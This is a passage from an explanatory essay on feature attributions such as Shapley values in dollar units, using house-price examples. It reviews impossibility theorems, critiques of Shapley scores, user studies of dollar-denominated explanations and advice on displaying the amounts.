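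Someone asking how a model arrived at a house price is in much the same position as the loan applicant, so independent replacement seems the better default. According to *Semiparametric Inference*, recent releases of TreeSHAP also use it by default, while *shapr* infers absent features. Two analysts could therefore report 60,000 and 30,000 dollars for the area of the same house. Scoring area and room count as one group would avoid this disagreement, because the group gets 60,000 dollars under either convention.

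### Why adding up gets in the way of what-if questions

Complete methods can mislead even when features are uncorrelated. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. For example, the user may want to know whether the predicted price of a 120-square-metre house would rise or fall with one more square metre. The user sees only the attributions and applies some rule to them to choose an answer.

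The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. There are two further assumptions:

- Some of the reference cases have values of the feature outside the small range that the user is asking about. A reference house of 100 square metres meets this condition for a question about 119 to 121 square metres.
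- The possible models include ones that behave in either way inside that range and are made of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough for this.

Let *p* be the user's lowest probability of a correct answer among all the models whose output rises, and *q* the lowest among those whose output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any rule,

$$p+q\le 1$$

A user who ignores the attributions and flips a coin gets one half plus one half, which is just as good.

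Two models that use only floor area illustrate the reason. Both predict 300,000 dollars for the reference house of 100 square metres and 360,000 dollars for a house of 120. In the first model, the predicted price rises by 3,000 dollars per square metre throughout. In the second, it rises to 390,000 dollars at 110 square metres and then falls by 3,000 dollars per square metre. Area is the only feature, so any complete method must give it +60,000 dollars in both models. But at 121 square metres, the first prediction rises to 363,000 dollars and the second falls to 357,000. The proof similarly keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the model elsewhere until the attribution reaches any chosen value. Two models that are identical near the input can therefore have very different attributions.

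Completeness, the property that the amounts add up, is part of the problem. It makes the amount for area depend on the price of a house 20 square metres smaller, while the user is asking only how the model behaves around 120 square metres. The gradient is not complete and does not divide up the price, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that it does detect whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change.

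Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on neural networks for five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded strongly to the feature. In almost every case, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Researchers do use attributions to answer such questions. In a study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

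The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative about every model. For a linear model, they give the direction of change exactly. The theorem is also narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But attributions can fail on simple models too. A single bend was enough in the example above, so *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is too dismissive in calling it unsurprising that simple scores can't capture a highly nonlinear model. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that for a family of simple one-feature curves, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong for at least a quarter of the models.

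One response is to make the scores depend only on the model's behaviour near the input. *VARSHAP* (2025) does this by basing the scores on variance, so they are in squared dollars and no longer divide up the predicted price.

### A garage that gets 5,000 dollars and changes nothing

João Marques-Silva and colleagues have criticised Shapley scores in several papers since 2023. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the current version of their criticism. One of its examples is a model with two yes-or-no features and outputs of 1, −1/2 and 3/2. Multiplying the output by 20,000 dollars and adding 280,000 dollars turns it into a model of house prices.

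| | No garage | Garage |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 270,000 | 310,000 |
| City centre | 300,000 | 300,000 |

All four kinds of house are equally common, so the two features are independent and both conventions for absent features give the same scores. The house to be explained is in the city centre and has a garage. Its predicted price is 300,000 dollars, and the average is 295,000.

If location comes first, it raises the expected price from 295,000 to 300,000 dollars, and the garage then adds nothing. If the garage comes first, it raises the expected price to 305,000 dollars, and location then lowers it to 300,000. The Shapley value is therefore 0 for location and +5,000 dollars for the garage. Yet removing the garage would not change this house's predicted price, and only a change of location could.

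Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to a smallest possible set of features that guarantees the prediction. Here, location alone guarantees the prediction of 300,000 dollars, so location is relevant and the garage is not. They consider scores misleading if an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant one gets zero. They also construct a continuous model in which the only relevant feature scores zero, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no features.

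Their remedy is to keep the Shapley formula but give a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. For this house, location then scores 1 and the garage scores 0. The scores always add up to 1 and have no unit. They also don't depend on how different the other prices are, so they would be the same if a suburban house without a garage cost 27,000 dollars instead of 270,000.

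Létoffé and colleagues compared the features that ranked highest under the two kinds of score on eleven datasets. The average agreement ranged from 0 for images of digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, where 1 means identical rankings. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the datasets with high agreement. Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is better, because the two kinds of score measure different things.

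### What the replies answer

One reply is that Shapley values are a form of accounting, and that they correctly divide the 5,000-dollar difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the features. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipated the argument that their measure and Shapley values might measure different things. They doubted that Shapley values could have any meaning that would not mislead people, and quoted an early promise that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get zero. That promise holds for features that have no influence on any prediction. The garage has no influence on this house's price, but it adds 40,000 dollars in the suburb. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish these two cases as local and global irrelevance. Shapley values therefore have a clear meaning as accounting, though a reader who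 expects a list of important features can still misunderstand them.

*The Explanation Game*, which predates this critique, offers a way to make the accounting question more precise. The scores are averages over the reference cases, as in the paper's bicycle rental example, so the 0 and the 5,000 dollars can each be broken down into scores for individual reference cases.

| Reference house | Gap to explain | Location | Garage |
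|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, no garage | +30,000 | +10,000 | +20,000 |
| Suburb, garage | −10,000 | −10,000 | 0 |
| City centre, no garage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| City centre, garage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +5,000 | 0 | +5,000 |

Location scores zero only because +10,000 and −10,000 dollars cancel. Stating the reference answers this half of the objection, since anyone who names a suburban house as the reference will see that location matters. It doesn't answer the other half, because the garage gets 20,000 dollars when the reference is a suburban house without a garage, even though removing it from the city-centre house would not change the prediction. That amount comes from the step in which a suburban house gains a garage. It is a legitimate share of the gap between the two predictions, but not an effect of the garage on the city-centre house.

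A user can measure that effect directly by running the model twice, once with the garage and once without. Both runs give 300,000 dollars. The impossibility theorem does not rule out this method, because the theorem applies only to users who rely on the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct tests, although they take many runs when many features can change at once. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, more than 90% of the time, whether small changes in ten features can move the output noticeably, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

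None of these replies makes an attribution a causal effect on the sale price or a fair price for a garage. The direct query shows what the model would predict for a house without a garage, but buyers may behave differently.

### The model's own error

The prediction may be wrong by more than the amount attributed to a feature. If the city-centre house sells for 280,000 dollars, the model's error is 20,000 dollars, four times the amount attributed to the garage. The scores don't assign any of this error to the features, because they divide up the prediction, not the sale price.

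The size of the error doesn't show whether the attributed amounts are right. The whole 20,000-dollar error may be due to a leaking roof that is not among the model's inputs, and the amounts for the features it does use could still be right. Even with a small error, the amounts can be wrong. If the room count always changes with the area, a model that uses only area and one that uses only rooms can make identical predictions for every real house. Independent replacement then attributes the 60,000 dollars to area in one model and to rooms in the other, and no test of accuracy on real houses can show which is closer to how buyers think.

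An analyst can roughly estimate the uncertainty by training the model several times on different samples of the data. If the amount attributed to the garage varies between −10,000 and +20,000 dollars, the figure of +5,000 dollars describes only one trained model, and an owner shouldn't use it to decide whether to build a garage.

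## Do people understand explanations better when they have units?

Letzgus and colleagues recommended explanations in the unit of the prediction without testing them on users, and left it to later experiments to measure how much users objectively gain. A direct test would explain the same predictions to two groups, showing one group amounts such as "+60,000 dollars" and the other a rank, a percentage or a bar without numbers. Nobody seems to have done this yet. The closest experiments compare explanations in dollars with no explanation or with another kind of explanation, so they can show whether the dollar amounts are useful, but not whether the unit is the reason.

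There is no strong reason to expect units to make explanations much easier to understand. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether explanations help users at all. Some formats make people better at predicting a model's output, while others make no difference or are associated with worse results.

### Dollar amounts compared with no explanation

The largest experiments are older than the question. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. Some people saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw its coefficients, for either two or eight features. The two-feature model was simple enough to remember:

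price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

People who saw this formula guessed the model's predictions better than every other group. In a pilot, their estimates were closer to the model's prediction even before they saw that prediction, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they had memorised the dollar amounts from earlier examples. A ranking could not have helped them do this, because knowing that bathrooms matter most doesn't give anyone a price. This result is probably the best evidence that the unit is useful, although none of the comparison groups saw a ranking.

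Understanding the model didn't make people better at estimating what an apartment had sold for. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula did no better than those who saw only a prediction. On unusual ones, seeing the coefficients made estimates worse. For one apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the model predicted $1,190,000, but the apartment had sold for $649,000. People who saw the coefficients made larger errors than people who saw only the prediction, and people who saw no model did best.

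This is surprising, because the dollar amounts should have made the mistake easier to spot. Few buyers would pay 350,000 dollars for a second bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In their last experiment, with 800 people, a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms largely removed the disadvantage.

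Those participants saw coefficients, which are the same for every apartment. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested actual attributions in dollars. 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction, and another also saw a table of SHAP values in dollars. A third group saw the same table, with highlights on the features where the model had information that people's own estimates tended to miss. The results below are for a model that used all six features.

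| Explanation | Reduction in people's average percentage error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 points | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| With SHAP values in dollars | 5.88 points | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| With SHAP values and highlights | 6.94 points | 6.50 to 7.38 |

The dollar amounts added nothing measurable to the prediction itself. The highlights did help, although they only pointed out where to look.

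However, the table may not have been a fair test of showing amounts in dollars. In the paper's example screen, the six scores add up to −22,300 dollars and the prediction is 134,900 dollars, so the reference value must be about 157,200 dollars, but the screen doesn't show it. Just below the scores, the screen does show the participant's own first estimate of 160,000 dollars. A participant could easily have read "−13,300 dollars" for the lack of a fireplace as a correction to that estimate.

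### Dollar amounts compared with other explanations

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) also compared explanations of predicted house prices. The 236 participants saw SHAP scores, a single counterfactual explanation, a counterfactual with ranges, or no explanation. The counterfactuals described changes to a house that would lower its predicted price by 50,000 euros, so they were in square metres and years instead of money. A counterfactual with ranges might be that the living area would have to be between 90 and 100 square metres.

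Only the group with ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so Röber and colleagues go too far when they say that their results clearly show the superiority of ranges. None of the three made people better at predicting the model's output for new houses. This result is less encouraging than the one for the two-feature formula in New York, perhaps because this model had ten features and no short formula to memorise.

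*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for dollar amounts. It uses a method borrowed from estate agents, who start from a similar house with a known price and adjust that price for each difference. The reference is a real house that the user can look at. In one example, reducing the living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the price by 76,800 dollars, and improving the condition from 3 to 4 adds 2,800 dollars.

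Zhang and colleagues asked 330 people to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the true price of a house or the true salary of an employee. Each person saw one of four explanations:

- similar cases with their known prices or salaries
- the same cases with a linear formula fitted to them
- the same cases with adjustments from a linear approximation of the model around each case
- the same cases with adjustments that follow the model's own predictions, changing one feature at a time

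Only the last version helped. People who saw it made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three groups. The linear adjustments were also in dollars, but people who saw them did about as well as people who saw no adjustments. Amounts in dollars and a familiar reference are therefore not enough unless the amounts also describe what the model does between the two houses. If the houses are very different, a linear approximation can end up far from the model's prediction, whereas the step-by-step adjustments end close to it.

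These adjustments are not Shapley values, because they change the features in only one order. In the area-times-rate model, they would give area either 60,000 or 80,000 dollars, depending on the order, while the Shapley value is the average, 70,000. The adjustments are more arbitrary but easier to picture, since each is the difference between the predictions for two specific houses. A property expert in one of Zhang and colleagues' interviews said that changing one feature at a time fits how appraisers work. An experiment that compared these adjustments with Shapley values for the same pair of houses would show whether averaging makes explanations harder to use.

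An explanation that is easy to understand can also mislead people more. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of a medical model, then asked about facts that the explanation gave and facts that it left open. One explanation was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, with unsigned values that added up to 1. When the chart contained the answer, 68% of people got it right, compared with 53% for a counterfactual. But people were worse at recognising what the chart left open, such as whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk. Those who wrongly thought the chart answered such a question were more confident than those who realised it didn't.

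Xuan and colleagues' charts had no unit, so their results don't show what a unit would change. An amount like "+5,000 dollars" at least gives a direction relative to the reference. It also looks like a price, so people may be even more confident when they misread it as one.

Other studies vary other aspects of the display. *CoAX* (2026) studies how people interpret scores with and without a sign. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) turns SHAP values into sentences that list the features by rank, but it compares versions that differ in which features they include. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), participants saw a score of −8.3 for a piece of furniture's height and 6.3 for its length. The screen described these as contributions to the price but gave no unit, so a reader couldn't tell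 whether 6.3 was an amount in dollars or a rate per centimetre. Adding the unit for half of the participants would have been enough to test its effect.

### Risk of death in years

Some models predict a quantity that few people can picture, so developers convert it into a more familiar unit. Measures of biological age, for example, convert the risk of death into an age. If a 60-year-old has a biological age of 65, blood tests and other health measures suggest that their risk of death is that of an average 65-year-old.

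A simplified version of the conversion shows how the years can also be split among features. Suppose that the average risk of death doubles every eight years. A 60-year-old smoker who exercises has 1.5 times the average risk for that age, because smoking multiplies it by 1.8 and exercise by 5/6. The number of additional years for a factor is eight times its base-2 logarithm.

| Feature | Factor | Years |
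|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1.8 | +6.8 |
| Exercise | 5/6 | −2.1 |
| Both | 1.5 | +4.7 |

The person's biological age is 64.7 years. The years add up because each one stands for the same change in the logarithm of the risk, so multiplying a log score by a constant converts it to years. This works only if the logarithm of the risk rises linearly with age. If the risk doubled every eight years up to 65 and every six years after that, the same factor would correspond to fewer years for an older person.

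ENABL Age, a 2023 measure, is also in years. According to *Joint association between physical exercise, caffeine intake, and biological ageing*, it predicts death within five years with an AUC of 0.89 and within ten years with an AUC of 0.91, in data from a large American health survey. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who survived. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUC doesn't show that someone with a score of 68 has the risk of an average 68-year-old.

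*A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* uses healthy people within about two years of a person's age as the reference for that person's SHAP values, and shifts the base value towards the person's actual age. The explanation of a 60-year-old's result therefore starts near 60 instead of at the average age of everyone in the data. Most patients probably have this comparison with healthy people their own age in mind.

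### Printing the amounts

The example screen from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* would be easier to read with a few changes.

| | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Average predicted price | 157,000 |
| No fireplace | −13,000 |
| Built in 1900 | −8,000 |
| Feature Y | −6,000 |
| Feature X | +5,000 |
| Two smaller contributions combined | 0 |
| **Predicted price** | **135,000** |
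| Typical error of the model | about 19,000 |

The first line now gives the reference value, so readers can see that the scores are changes from 157,000 dollars and not from their own estimate. If the reference is a particular house, the explanation should also list its main features, because many different houses have the same price.

The sixth line combines two small contributions, −1,100 dollars for the garage and +1,000 for the living area. Their sum hides that they nearly cancel, which would matter if they were −11,000 and +10,000. It is therefore better to decide which features to combine by the size of each contribution, not their sum. The label should also give the number of features in the line, since 40 features at 500 dollars each add up to 20,000.

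The rounded numbers above happen to add up, but rounded numbers often don't. Scores of 1,450, 1,400 and 1,350 dollars add up to 4,200. Rounded to the nearest thousand, they become three scores of 1,000 and a total of 4,000. One solution is to give the missing thousand to the score that lost the most in rounding, which makes the scores 2,000, 1,000 and 1,000. These add up, but the first feature seems to contribute twice as much as the second, although they differ by only 50 dollars. A separate line for the rounding difference is less tidy but doesn't distort any score.

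**Digits.** The original screen shows the garage's contribution to the nearest 100 dollars, but the model's average error is 14.3%, or about 19,000 dollars for a house at this price. The extra digits are correct as part of the sum, and an auditor may need them, but a buyer may take them as a sign that the model is accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues rounded their predictions to the nearest 100,000 dollars, which was reasonable because their two-feature model was off by an average of about 178,000 dollars on the ten ordinary apartments in the test. They also replaced each coefficient with a round number within a quarter of its standard error, which is a sensible rule for linear models.

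Software that estimates Shapley values from random orders adds sampling error. In the area-times-rate model, the two possible amounts for area are 20,000 dollars apart, so the standard deviation is 10,000 dollars. With 100 random orders, the standard error of the average is 10,000/√100, or 1,000 dollars. The display could then show "70,000 ± 2,000 dollars". Four times as many orders would halve the error.

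Readers may confuse this margin with the error of the prediction. In a test of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that plots the effects of features, one participant mistook the plotted uncertainty for the uncertainty of the model's prediction, even though all the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning. If there is enough computing time, it is simpler to sample until the margin is too small to affect the rounded numbers, and then leave it out. Otherwise, the label should make clear that the margin comes from calculating the scores.

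A waterfall chart draws each contribution as a bar that starts where the previous one ended, so the reader can follow the sum from the reference value to the prediction. Rousseeuw offers a similar "staircase" version of his plot as an option, but notes that it looks busier than a plot with all contributions side by side and that its appearance depends more on the order of the features. Changing the order moves the bars up or down without changing their lengths. Side-by-side bars that start from a common zero line are easier to compare. Letzgus and Müller consider simple bar charts sufficient for explaining single data points to wind energy experts. To explain the behaviour of a whole model, they plot the contributions against wind speed, because the result looks like the power curves these experts already use.

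Some readers would rather have no chart. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which asked experts about explanations under European data protection law, participants found the design of SHAP plots confusing, and one said written text was usually easier to understand. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that adding text written for the reader's situation made SHAP plots easier for laypeople to understand, while doctors saw little difference between that text and generic text. That study had only seven participants, so its results are weak evidence. A table like the one above is a reasonable default for someone who has to check or use the amounts, and it can include a sentence such as "The missing fireplace lowers the predicted price by about 13,000 dollars compared with the average."

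Showing less at first also helps. Several people in Zhang and colleagues' interviews found the full list of step-by-step adjustments overwhelming, but they generally liked being able to open it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's details until the user asks for them. They also suggest asking users for their own estimate before showing them the model's, since this may encourage them to look closely at the case and notice, for example, that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms.
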